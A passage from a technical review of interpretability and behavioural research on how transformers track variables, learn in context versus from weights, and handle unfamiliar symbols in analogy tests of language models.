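Another experiment tested whether the model keeps a complete list of variables and their values. From the state at the end of a line, a linear classifier could recover a variable's value at most 31 per cent of the time, and the complete list only 9 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the variables that matter for the answer. But the question comes at the end, and the states on earlier lines cannot depend on it, so the model cannot select the relevant variables while processing those lines. It seems more likely that the values are spread across the program, each stored at the right-hand side of its own line, where the patching experiments found them. The classifier was applied only to the states at line breaks. If so, the model has no single table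 like Smolensky's.

### Letters whose meaning changes in every sequence

The digit 3 means 3 in every one of these programs. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses letters whose meanings change from one sequence to the next. The model sees facts such as "xy=z", which means that combining x with y gives z, and has to complete the last one. It can learn what each letter stands for only from the other facts in the sequence.

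The facts come from groups, which are sets with an operation that follows certain rules. One example is a clock with the four hours 0, 1, 2 and 3, on which 1 + 3 = 0. In one sequence w, x, y and z might stand for these hours in order, and in another x might stand for 3 or for an element of a different group. The model has four layers with eight heads each, and it trained on sequences of 200 facts, written with 16 letters, from groups of up to ten elements. It learned to complete facts almost perfectly even when neither the fact nor its reversal, "yx=", appeared elsewhere in the sequence.

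Todd and colleagues tested five ways to find an answer, using sequences that provide the facts each one needs. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer from the same fact | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Copy it from the reversed fact | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Recognise an element that changes nothing, such as 0 on the clock | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Rule out every other answer | 97.0 | 92.0 |
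| Combine several facts, using (xy)z = x(yz) | 60.2 | 56.5 |

Head 3.6, in the last layer, does most of the copying. Patching it into a sequence where copying is impossible raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. In groups where xy and yx can differ, the head still promotes whichever letter it attends to, even if that letter is wrong.

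Head 3.6 also helps with identity elements, which leave other elements unchanged. If w stands for 0 in clock arithmetic, then the answer to "wx=" must be x. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both letters in the question, w and x. Head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that show w is the identity and lowers its score, leaving x as the answer. When the researchers inserted a false fact that made another letter look like the identity, the model suppressed that letter instead.

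The fourth method is elimination. Suppose the clock sequence contains "xx=y", "xy=z" and "xw=x", and the question is "xz=". The answer must be one of the letters that have appeared together, which are w, x, y and z. Combining x with two different elements of a group never gives the same result, so the answer can't be y, z or x and must be w. Todd and colleagues found one subspace that promotes letters from the same group and another that demotes those already ruled out. Replacing the first with its counterpart from another sequence changed the answer as predicted 99.8 per cent of the time. They had trained the subspace to produce this result, so the figure shows that such a subspace exists but does not by itself show that the model normally uses it this way.

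Identity, elimination and combining facts could together solve about 85 per cent of the problems where copying is impossible, averaged over different numbers of facts, and the model solved 87 per cent. Identity and elimination, which the model has clearly mastered, cover about 68 of the 85 points. Combining facts covers the other 17, but the model is right only about 60 per cent of the time on problems that need it. If it succeeds with each method as often as it did in the table, the three together would solve about 76 per cent of the problems. Roughly an eighth of its correct answers would then come from something else, perhaps guessing between the last few candidates.

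The model was also almost perfect on groups of eight elements that it had not trained on. It did well on semigroups, which need not have an identity element and where elimination may not work. This is surprising because the only rule semigroups must follow is (xy)z = x(yz), which is the rule the model is worst at using. It did less well on quasigroups, which need not follow this rule but allow elimination, although it did better on the quasigroup problems that elimination could solve. It failed on magmas, which need not follow any rule. No method could succeed there without copying, because the other facts don't determine the answer.

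None of the four methods the model uses well requires it to work out that x stands for 1. It can rule out y, z and x without knowing anything about clocks. If it had worked out what every letter stood for, combining facts should have been about as easy as those four. So in this task, the model seems to learn how the letters relate to each other rather than bind each letter to a value.

### Chains of implications

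In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), Maltoni and Ferrara study chains like those of Wu and colleagues, but their models need more help. Each problem has five rules, such as "K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B, D → E", and the model must decide whether another rule, such as "A → E", follows from them. The letters come from a set of 20, and there are about 469 billion possible problems, too many for the model to memorise.

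A model with two layers and no MLPs learned this task when its training examples included the chain, "A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E", before the answer. Each step then needs only one lookup. After writing "A → B", the model copies B to start the next rule, then finds the rule that begins with B and copies what follows, which is close to what an induction head does. When the models had to give the answer without the chain, they did not learn the task, except where accidental patterns in the data revealed the answer.

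Wu and colleagues' transformer follows up to four hops without writing out intermediate steps. It is much deeper than Maltoni and Ferrara's, which probably helps, and its programs are in a more convenient order. Each variable gets its value before another line refers to it, so the digit can move down the program from line to line. Maltoni and Ferrara shuffle their rules. In the example, "A → B" comes after "B → C", and "D → E" comes after both, so a single pass down the list cannot follow the chain. Neither study changes only the order, so it is unclear how much of the difference the order explains.

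### Any value, or any familiar value?

Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the letter-digit combinations out of the training data, and the model handled them as well as the rest, so it can give a variable a value that the variable never had in training. However, none of these experiments tests an untrained token. The letters and digits had all appeared in training, as had every name, drink and country in the other studies. Todd and colleagues' letters have no fixed meaning, but all 16 appeared many times in training, as both inputs and outputs.

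The mechanisms suggest that an untrained name would be easier to handle than an untrained value. To look up "a", the model only has to match it with an earlier "a", and can then find the value through a tag or an order number that does not depend on the name. If the value is untrained, the model has to carry its vector to the end and then output the value, and Lazić and colleagues' models often failed at this output step.

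Wu and colleagues' model might fail on an eleventh digit for another reason. The heads that carry values learned to do so with ten digits, and changing ten components of the residual stream was enough to change most answers. A new digit's vector might lie largely outside those components, in which case the heads might lose much of what distinguishes it from the other digits. Smolensky's table, by contrast, would store the new digit as easily as the old ones. The evidence for transformers supports the narrower claim that their variables can take any familiar value, including in combinations absent from training.

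## Which training conditions produce the ability and which remove it

A model learns to use its context only if doing so lowers its training loss. Suppose "Zv" often follows "Kq" in the training data. The model can store this pair in its weights (in-weights learning), or it can find an earlier "Kq" in the same document and copy the token after it (in-context learning). Both may predict the training data equally well, but when a new document pairs "Kq" with a different token, only in-context learning can adapt to the new pairing.

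### Why rare tokens favour the context

If a million training examples are spread evenly over ten tokens, the model has 100,000 examples to learn a stored fact about each token from, but it has only ten per token if they are spread over 100,000 tokens. A copying circuit uses the same matrices for every token, so it learns from all million examples in both cases. Copying therefore gains an advantage as the tokens become more varied. The diversity term ρ in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this reasoning, as is Lazić and colleagues' finding that logic models generalised better after training on more predicates.

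Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, turn the competition into a simple model:

prediction = α × in-weights prediction + (1 − α) × in-context prediction

The gate α can take a different value for each input. The in-weights predictor ignores the context and keeps a separate estimate for each item it has to label. With C possible labels and N examples of an item, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

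½(C − 1) × log(N) / N

With ten labels, this is 1.04 after ten examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the one in question. Some weight always goes to irrelevant items, so more data cannot reduce its loss below a certain minimum. That minimum is about 0.03 in one setting that Chan and colleagues plot, where one of the eight labelled items in the context is irrelevant. By these formulas, the in-context predictor does better until the model has seen an item roughly 2,000 times. Chan and colleagues prove that with standard gradient methods, the gate learns to favour whichever predictor does better on each input.

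The floor depends on how sharply the in-context predictor can attend, which the paper's model limits. A real attention head that put almost all its weight on the right item would have a lower floor, and predictions from stored facts might take much longer to surpass it.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found in experiments that in-context learning emerged when the training data had many rare classes, when items appeared in bursts, and when their meanings changed from one context to another. It could coexist with in-weights learning if the data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language.

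### A small model that learns to abstract

Li and Webb examine which training data lead a model to develop the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found in large language models. Each prompt contains one complete three-word group and the first two words of the next, and the model has to predict the missing word. Half the prompts follow the pattern ABA and half follow ABB. In the ABA prompt "bem zog bem ras fen", for example, the answer is "ras". The researchers draw the four different tokens in each prompt at random from the vocabulary. They train a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, from scratch on only these prompts.

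Patching activations between ABA and ABB prompts whose first group ended in the same token showed that the rule appeared in the first layer, at the third token, where three heads carried it. These heads attended from the third token to its earlier copy. Their outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, whatever the tokens, which matches the behaviour of symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B.

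To apply the rule, the model first represents, at the last position, which of the two new words is A and which is B, and later which of them is the answer. Li and Webb showed this by training a classifier on prompts that followed one rule, where the word in a given role is always the answer, and testing it on prompts that followed the other rule, where that word never is. The classifier tracked the role every time in the first five layers and the answer every time from the eighth layer on. Li and Webb describe this change as a rotation of the residual stream, based on a plot of its main dimensions. The classifier confirms that the change happens, but another kind of transformation could produce the same result.

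### Which kinds of variety mattered

Li and Webb average the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. They then take a new ABA prompt and, at that position in every layer at once, subtract the ABA average and add the ABB average. For ABB prompts, they do the reverse. Their main measure is the flip rate, which is how often the model then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. A high rate means that one vector can change the rule the model follows, whatever the tokens are.

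| What varied | Flip rate with least variety | Flip rate with most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts: 200, or 100,000 and more | near 0% | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one slot: all, or none | near 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary: 50 tokens, or 500 and more | 0% | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens: two, or ten | 5% | 95% |

The 200 prompts in the first row can contain at most 800 of the vocabulary's 10,000 tokens, so at least 92 per cent of the tokens were untrained. If the test prompts drew on the whole vocabulary, as the description suggests, the model usually had to output a token it had never seen, and it might have failed at that even if it had learned the rule. The last row changes both the number of rules and the group size, because its ten rules use groups of five tokens instead of three.

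The second row is the best evidence about shortcuts. Suppose "bem" only ever fills slot A in training and "zog" only slot B. The model can then recognise "bem zog bem" as ABA because the third word is an A-word, without comparing it with the other words. All models did well on prompts like those in training. Li and Webb swapped the slots at test time, so that A-words filled slot B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed if every token had been tied to one slot in training, but models with larger vocabularies still answered correctly. These larger-vocabulary models could have used the shortcut too, but they would have had to store thousands of facts instead of 100, whereas the same circuit can compare words in a vocabulary of any size.

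With 50 or 100 tokens, the model reached 95 per cent accuracy while its flip rate was still at or near zero, and the flip rate rose only after much more training. Li and Webb interpret this as a statistical solution that later gives way to a symbolic one. But they do not identify the early solution, and when no token is tied to a slot, the identity of a single token gives no information about the rule. The model might detect repetitions separately for each token and record the result differently for each one. Adding one average vector would then not flip the result. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it became accurate on the 50-token task, possibly because it had no room for 50 separate solutions.

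The flip rate does not show whether the model represents variables, and neither do the patching results for large models. With two rules, a single yes-or-no signal at the third token would be enough to produce the same flip rate.

### Does the architecture matter?

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. Using a vocabulary of 10,000, they tested transformers with separate MLP weights for each position, with the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and with a small network in place of the dot product in attention. The first two had flip rates of 100 per cent and the third about 90. A network without attention also reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

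All these networks, including the one without attention, look up each token in an embedding matrix that every position shares. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply to networks with this shared matrix, and Li and Webb never removed it. Their experiments therefore show that attention is unnecessary for this task, which agrees with Tong and Pehlevan's results, but not that architecture is irrelevant.

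A second task gave similar results. The input lists two pairs of tokens and repeats the first member of one pair, and the model must supply its partner. The researchers swapped the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair", much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped binding IDs. The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five and close to 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. It fell only to 44 per cent when each token always appeared on the same side of a pair, perhaps because knowing that "bem" always comes first is not enough to identify its partner.

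Li and Webb's well-trained models had seen every token many times, so the results concern familiar tokens in new combinations. These models lacked symbolic induction and retrieval heads, which Li and Webb suspect would develop only with training on a greater variety of rules.

### When induction heads appear

In ordinary language models, one can at least predict when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text, using the prefix-matching score to detect the heads. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text segments the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the length of each segment in tokens. The heads emerged after about this many updates:

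updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 segments of 1,024 tokens, this means the heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 segments, they form after about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. A bigger batch therefore makes the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

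The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the prediction also contains B and C. But the timing was also very similar when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations from other random starting points.

The formula assumes that the heads form at all. With segments of 16 tokens or fewer they did not, probably because such short texts seldom repeat a pair of tokens. To find out how much repetition a model needs, the researchers generated artificial text and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where some other token B followed A the first time. Reliability is how often B then follows again. The boundary between models that developed induction heads and models that did not lay at about

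reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

B has to follow again 37 per cent of the time if a tenth of the tokens are repeats of this kind, and 89 per cent of the time if only one in a hundred is. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A product code or surname whose parts stay together throughout a document is therefore good training material for induction heads, even if it is rare in the data.

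Repetition was not always enough. When the researchers generated text in which each token was independent of the previous one, except for the repetitions they imposed, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, although other measures showed some copying. A Zipfian distribution and groups of similar words helped only when repetition was near the boundary.

### Why the ability can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can lose its in-context ability when it is trained for much longer than in earlier studies. Until then, most researchers had assumed that a model keeps the ability once it has it. The model in the study sees eight labelled images of handwritten characters and has to label a ninth. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can copy their label. But each of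 the 1,600 characters keeps its label throughout training, so the model can also memorise the labels. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave two characters new labels, 0 and 1, which the model could learn only from the context.

Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss continued to improve. The earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of these ran for 50 million. Deeper models did not keep the ability longer. Training on more characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. A moderately Zipfian distribution delayed both the peak and the decline, but with a very skewed distribution the ability never emerged. Only L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to preserve the ability.

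The gating model explains part of this, because with more examples even rare items become familiar enough for the transformer to use stored facts instead of the context. Chan and colleagues tested this with small transformers that labelled noisy vectors from five common and five rare classes. Models with more training examples relied less on the context, and stopped using it for common classes first. With 95 rare classes, the ability persisted at larger training set sizes, and with twice as much noise, which makes memorising harder, it did not decline at all. They trained every model for 50,000 updates and varied only the number of examples, so these results concern the amount of data, not the length of training.

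More data thus removed the ability in these models but helped to create it in Li and Webb's. The difference is whether the data contain fixed facts that a model can memorise. Chan and colleagues' classes always have the same labels, so each further example makes the memorised label more accurate. In Li and Webb's standard task, "bem" is the answer in some prompts and not in others, so memorising it would not help, however many examples the model saw.

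Singh and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain. Every training context contained the answer, so the model could have done the task perfectly without storing any labels, and Chan and colleagues do not explain this case. Inexact matches may be part of the reason. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persisted when the context contained the exact image the model had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. Repeated tokens always match exactly, so in-context learning may be less likely to decline for copying in text than for classifying images. Singh and colleagues did see a decline with embeddings from a language model, but they had grouped similar tokens into classes of five, which again made the matches inexact.

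### What resetting the embeddings preserves

In all these tests, the model had seen the items in training, and only the labels or combinations were new. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) test whether a model can also use the context when a token's embedding contains no information. They call this ability structural in-context learning. They replace the embeddings of one or more tokens with random vectors and check whether the model can still do the task. Ordinary, or "conditional", in-context learning is success with the embeddings unchanged.

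The first task is to identify parts of speech. In "the gluck is wug", an English speaker can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish nouns from adjectives using the internal states of checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models that predict missing words. They then applied it to sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy". Accuracy rose early in the models' training and then dropped to chance. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models also shifted during training from classifying a word by its position to classifying it by its identity.

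A small model trained from scratch showed the same rise and fall on a harder task, where it had to output the new tokens. Given "dog is happy", it had to answer the query "dog" with "happy dog dog" and the query "happy" with "happy happy happy". The vocabulary had 10,000 words, and a tenth of them could serve as either noun or adjective. The model learned to use the context only when the vocabulary included these ambiguous words. Its accuracy on random vectors still fell to zero, even when it continued to use the context for familiar words. When the training data were highly skewed, it also failed on the rarest tenth of its own vocabulary.

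The model lost the ability at the same time as its embeddings changed. As it learned which words were nouns, the embeddings formed two groups, far from where a random vector would lie. Later layers then presumably adapted to inputs from these groups.

Anand and colleagues tried to prevent this with active forgetting, which Lazić and colleagues also used. Resetting all embeddings every 1,000 steps made the model nearly perfect on unseen random vectors for every distribution they tried, but it could no longer store anything about particular words. They therefore introduced temporary forgetting, which stops the resets after a set number of steps. The model remained nearly perfect on random vectors and also learned to rely on stored information for common words. In a second task, similar to Singh and colleagues' but with tokens instead of images, they reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for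 the first 8,000. The model then used stored labels for common tokens about 90 per cent as much as a normally trained model did. L2 regularisation, which had seemed to preserve in-context learning for familiar items, did not preserve it for random vectors.

Anand and colleagues had to search for suitable settings, and the ability sometimes disappeared if the resets stopped too early. In Lazić and colleagues' logic problems, a standard transformer lost the ability whenever the resets stopped. A difference between the tests may explain this. Anand and colleagues insert a fresh random vector after training, whereas Lazić and colleagues' untrained tokens were in the vocabulary throughout training, so their vectors could collapse. Temporary forgetting may preserve a model's ability to handle a new vector without preventing the vectors of unused tokens from collapsing.

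### A fresh vector for every token in every text

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) reset the token vectors for every training text. Each token gets a new random vector, which is used for both input and output within that text. The model therefore cannot store anything about a particular token, and no token is less familiar to it than any other. It has to assign "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because the second is the first with each letter consistently replaced by another.

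It can still predict text surprisingly well by working out what each symbol stands for. If *p* is the true distribution of the language, the ideal predictor of this kind is

p′(text) = average over all exchanges of symbols of p(text with the exchange undone)

Each new symbol makes some exchanges less likely. In "Joe's zat was taken off zy wind", for example, "z" must stand for "b" or something close to it, except that "zat" would then be "bat", and only later sentences settle the matter. Huang and colleagues prove that the average difference between this predictor and the true distribution falls below ε once the text is longer than about

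*d* / ε⁴

where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and the formula omits logarithmic factors. Going from 128 characters to 32,000 tokens makes the necessary text at least 250 times longer.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with 150 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens. With single characters as tokens, perplexity at the end of the text was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. That is about 1.75 bits of uncertainty per character instead of 1, though Huang and colleagues call the results almost comparable. The model had nevertheless identified the characters. A small trained network could recover the key of a substitution cipher from the model's internal states, with an average precision of 99.6 per cent near the end of the text.

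The models did much better than ordinary models of the same size on two tasks with arbitrary symbols: looking up a symbol's partner in a list, and rearranging symbols in the way that earlier examples show. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training text and vocabulary | Look-up, ordinary | Look-up, random vectors | Rearranging, ordinary | Rearranging, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
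| Mixed text, characters | 48.5 | 91.8 | 27.7 | 59.4 |
| Mixed text, 32,000 tokens | 21.5 | 92.1 | 22.8 | 55.6 |
| Program code, 32,000 tokens | 4.3 | 80.2 | 8.6 | 67.4 |

Randomising every token in a text removes everything a language model normally learns about words. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, most occur once or not at all in a short text, which gives the model little chance to infer what they mean. It cannot state that Paris is in France unless the text contains both the fact and enough evidence to identify the words. Huang and colleagues consider such models unsuitable for practical use, so as a compromise they randomised only a fifth of the tokens in each text. On BIG-bench, a varied set of language tasks, this was 25 per cent more likely to improve performance than to harm it.

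### Evidence from larger language models

Nobody in these studies pretrained large models on data with different amounts of token diversity. The results on vocabulary size, skewed distributions and temporary forgetting come from small models trained on artificial tasks. The evidence for larger models comes only from saved checkpoints and a little fine-tuning.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula covers the widest range of models, including Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters, though they trained none above 350 million themselves. Anand and colleagues also used Pythia, looking for the loss of structural in-context learning in checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter version. The model had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with a random vector for X and ordinary letters for Y and Z. They counted an answer as right if the model gave Z a higher probability than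 Y. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance, but it became almost perfect when X was also an ordinary letter.

A result below chance suggests that the model is making a consistent mistake. GPT-2 Large got only 2 per cent of the answers right, so it nearly always preferred Y. An induction head would also favour Y, because Y followed "all X are" the first time, though the preference could also arise because Y occurs more often than Z. The model may therefore have recognised the new token as a repeat but failed at the next step, from Y to Z.

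Anand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors at each step and leaving the stored embeddings unchanged. Accuracy with a new token rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy with letters hardly changed, going from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, accuracy with a new token was still far below chance. A pretrained model can thus regain at least part of the ability with little extra training. But the test covers only one form of argument, and the model never had to output the new token.

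Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to answer with a new word from its prompt. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told the model in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in an invented city, "Kjheergg", and asked where she lives. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorised city. Even when it answered with the invented city, it gave the memorised one a higher probability than the original model did. The experiment tested only facts that the model had just memorised, so it does not show that the model became worse at using the context for anything else.

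## How well the ability holds in behavioural tests

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of a set of logic problems when the statements are named P and Q, but only 60 per cent of the same problems when they are named "orange" and "Tuesday". The logic has not changed, so the model seems to depend partly on the names. Researchers can run a substitution test like this on any model that answers questions, including commercial models whose weights they cannot see. Much of the argument over whether language models reason abstractly is based on such tests.

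Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain the reasoning behind tests that compare a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar versions of a problem. A model that reasons abstractly should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on shortcuts or on similarity to its training data should do much worse on the unfamiliar version. The comparison is valid only if the two versions differ only in their symbols, which is hard to arrange.

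### What else changes with the symbols

New names are often rarer than the old ones, so the model may have poorer vectors for them. They may also be longer. A tokeniser keeps "P" whole but could split a random string of 20 characters into a dozen tokens, which the model must copy in the right order each time it writes the name. Lazić and colleagues' small logic models made more errors when invented words were one letter longer than those in training. A word like "Tuesday" also has associations that "P" lacks, and new numbers can make a sum harder.

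Researchers can control for some of this by counting tokens, matching words for frequency, or asking the model about the new symbols before using them in a problem. They can also give both versions to people, because people do better with familiar content too, as Lewis and Mitchell point out. A drop in a model's score is therefore a sign of a weakness specific to models only if people's scores fall less.

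The best-known tests put familiar tokens into new roles, so their results do not apply to untrained tokens.

### Letter strings in invented alphabets

The longest dispute over a substitution test concerns letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Harder problems also require generalising, for example to a reversed string or one with every letter doubled.

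Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had been right 60 per cent of the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 73 per cent of the time. Most of the advantage came from problems that required no generalisation. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without direct training.

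The problems were new, but the alphabet must occur very often in the training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the tests could not establish reasoning about truly new problems. They tried a shuffled alphabet that begins with "x y l k w b f z t n" and ends with "p d i c s e". In this alphabet, "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", so "p d i c" should become "p d i s". GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

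Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically. They made 28 alphabets, seven each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 letters moved. They wrote 420 problems without generalisation for each number of moved letters, 420 more with the ordinary alphabet, and 40 with alphabets of ten symbols. Every prompt included the whole alphabet. They also recruited 263 people, who attempted 14 problems each. The table gives percentage accuracy over all the alphabets.

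| Generalisations required | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On problems without generalisation, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. The hardest problems are much less informative, because the accuracy of a solver who already fails most of them with the ordinary alphabet can't fall much further.

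The averages also mix the alphabets in different proportions. Symbols made up 14 per cent of people's problems without generalisation but 2 per cent of the models'. People did much worse on problems that combined symbols with one generalisation, and GPT-3 was never tested on such problems because the model was no longer available. The near-tie between people and GPT-3 in the second row is therefore misleading.

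Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use the new alphabets by asking for the letter after or before a given letter. GPT-4 was right at least 97 per cent of the time, even for letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 named the preceding letter correctly only 75 per cent of the time if either letter had moved. Because GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbour when asked, its frequent failures on the analogies are harder to attribute to the new alphabets.

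### Was counting the obstacle?

The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, had already replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell with similar results. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argue that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to convert each letter to its position in the list, which requires counting, and language models are known to count badly. If this is why models fail, the test measures counting rather than analogy.

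To test this, Webb and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 300 problems where the letters moved one step along Hodel and West's alphabet and 300 where they moved two. They then gave 60 of each kind to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. For comparison, 99 people each attempted six one-step problems, and 97 others each attempted six two-step problems. People did better than GPT-4 without code but about as well as GPT-4 with it. Going by the errors that Webb and colleagues list, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 one-step problems and 30 of the 60 two-step ones. It did about as well on a second shuffled alphabet, so it probably had not memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

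However, GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the written reasoning. A run with reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

The errors do not all suggest counting either. In one type of two-step problem, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it did not use code to measure the step, which fits the counting explanation. But it also failed all 20 problems about repairing a sequence, and 16 of its answers followed another rule that fitted the example. Letter-string examples often fit more than one rule. For example, one problem changes "x k l y w" to "x y l k w", which sorts the letters by the shuffled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters.

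Lewis and Mitchell answer that counting is unnecessary. To find what follows "c" in a printed alphabet, a solver only has to find "c" and read the next letter, without knowing that "c" is the 24th. GPT-4's results on the neighbour check support this claim, at least for one-step problems. But naming a neighbour on request is easier than working out from an example which neighbour is needed, so the check does not show that GPT-4 failed at analogy.

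Both sides accept limits to their case. Webb and colleagues concede that people do not solve these problems by running code, and that a full account will have to examine the model's internal mechanisms. Lewis and Mitchell allow that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, and they did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering. The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2025), limits its title and claim to GPT models.

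### Repetition carries over better than order

New symbols do not always reduce accuracy. Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on three-by-three grids with a missing digit to find. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy (81.0 per cent with digits and 79.2 with symbols) or people's (71.5 and 70.4). Because symbols have no natural order, the researchers had left out grids in which the digits rise or fall, so the remaining rules depend only on which cells contain the same symbols.

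GPT-4 depended much more on the layout. When the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always in the bottom right corner, its accuracy fell to 47.7 per cent, while people scored 77.1 per cent. If a test had changed the symbols and the layout together, researchers could easily have attributed this drop to the symbols.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between repetition and order in letter strings. The researchers gave five short problems in each of three alphabets (Latin, Greek and a list of keyboard symbols) to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each model took about 55 variants of the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

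| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

All four models got worse with each step away from the Latin alphabet, while neither children nor adults did. The same five rules recurred in every alphabet, so practice may have helped people with the less familiar ones, but the models could also have learned from their earlier answers, which they could see. The Greek results are harder to compare between people and models, because people saw Greek letters while the models saw names such as "alpha", which may take more than one token.

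The scoring also lowered GPT-4o's result. If "a b" becomes "a c", then "g h" can become "g i", or "g c" if the rule is to replace the last letter with c. Stevenson and colleagues counted only "g i" as correct. Adults and children never gave answers of the "g c" kind, but GPT-4o did 13 per cent of the time. Accepting both kinds would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65 to 78 per cent, still below the adults' 89.

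In separate tests of each rule, the models had no trouble repeating letters or symbols in any alphabet. They struggled with symbols when a rule required the preceding item or the item two places ahead. Unlike repetition, which works for any token, these rules require knowing the order of a particular alphabet.

Yang and colleagues' patching experiments suggest a possible reason. Llama-3.1 70B seemed to retrieve "y" first and then convert it to "z". If the weights store the step from "y" to "z", that step does not help in an invented alphabet, and the model has to look up the next symbol in the printed list. An ordinary induction head could find the item immediately after a symbol, but not the one before it or two places ahead. Nobody seems to have tested whether this causes the errors. It cannot be the full explanation, because Claude 3.5 identified neighbours about equally well in all three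 alphabets when asked directly, yet did much worse on the analogies with symbols.

These results are recent, but the models tested all date from 2024. Stevenson and colleagues also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. There seem to be no published results on these problems for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

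### Renaming the statements in a logic problem

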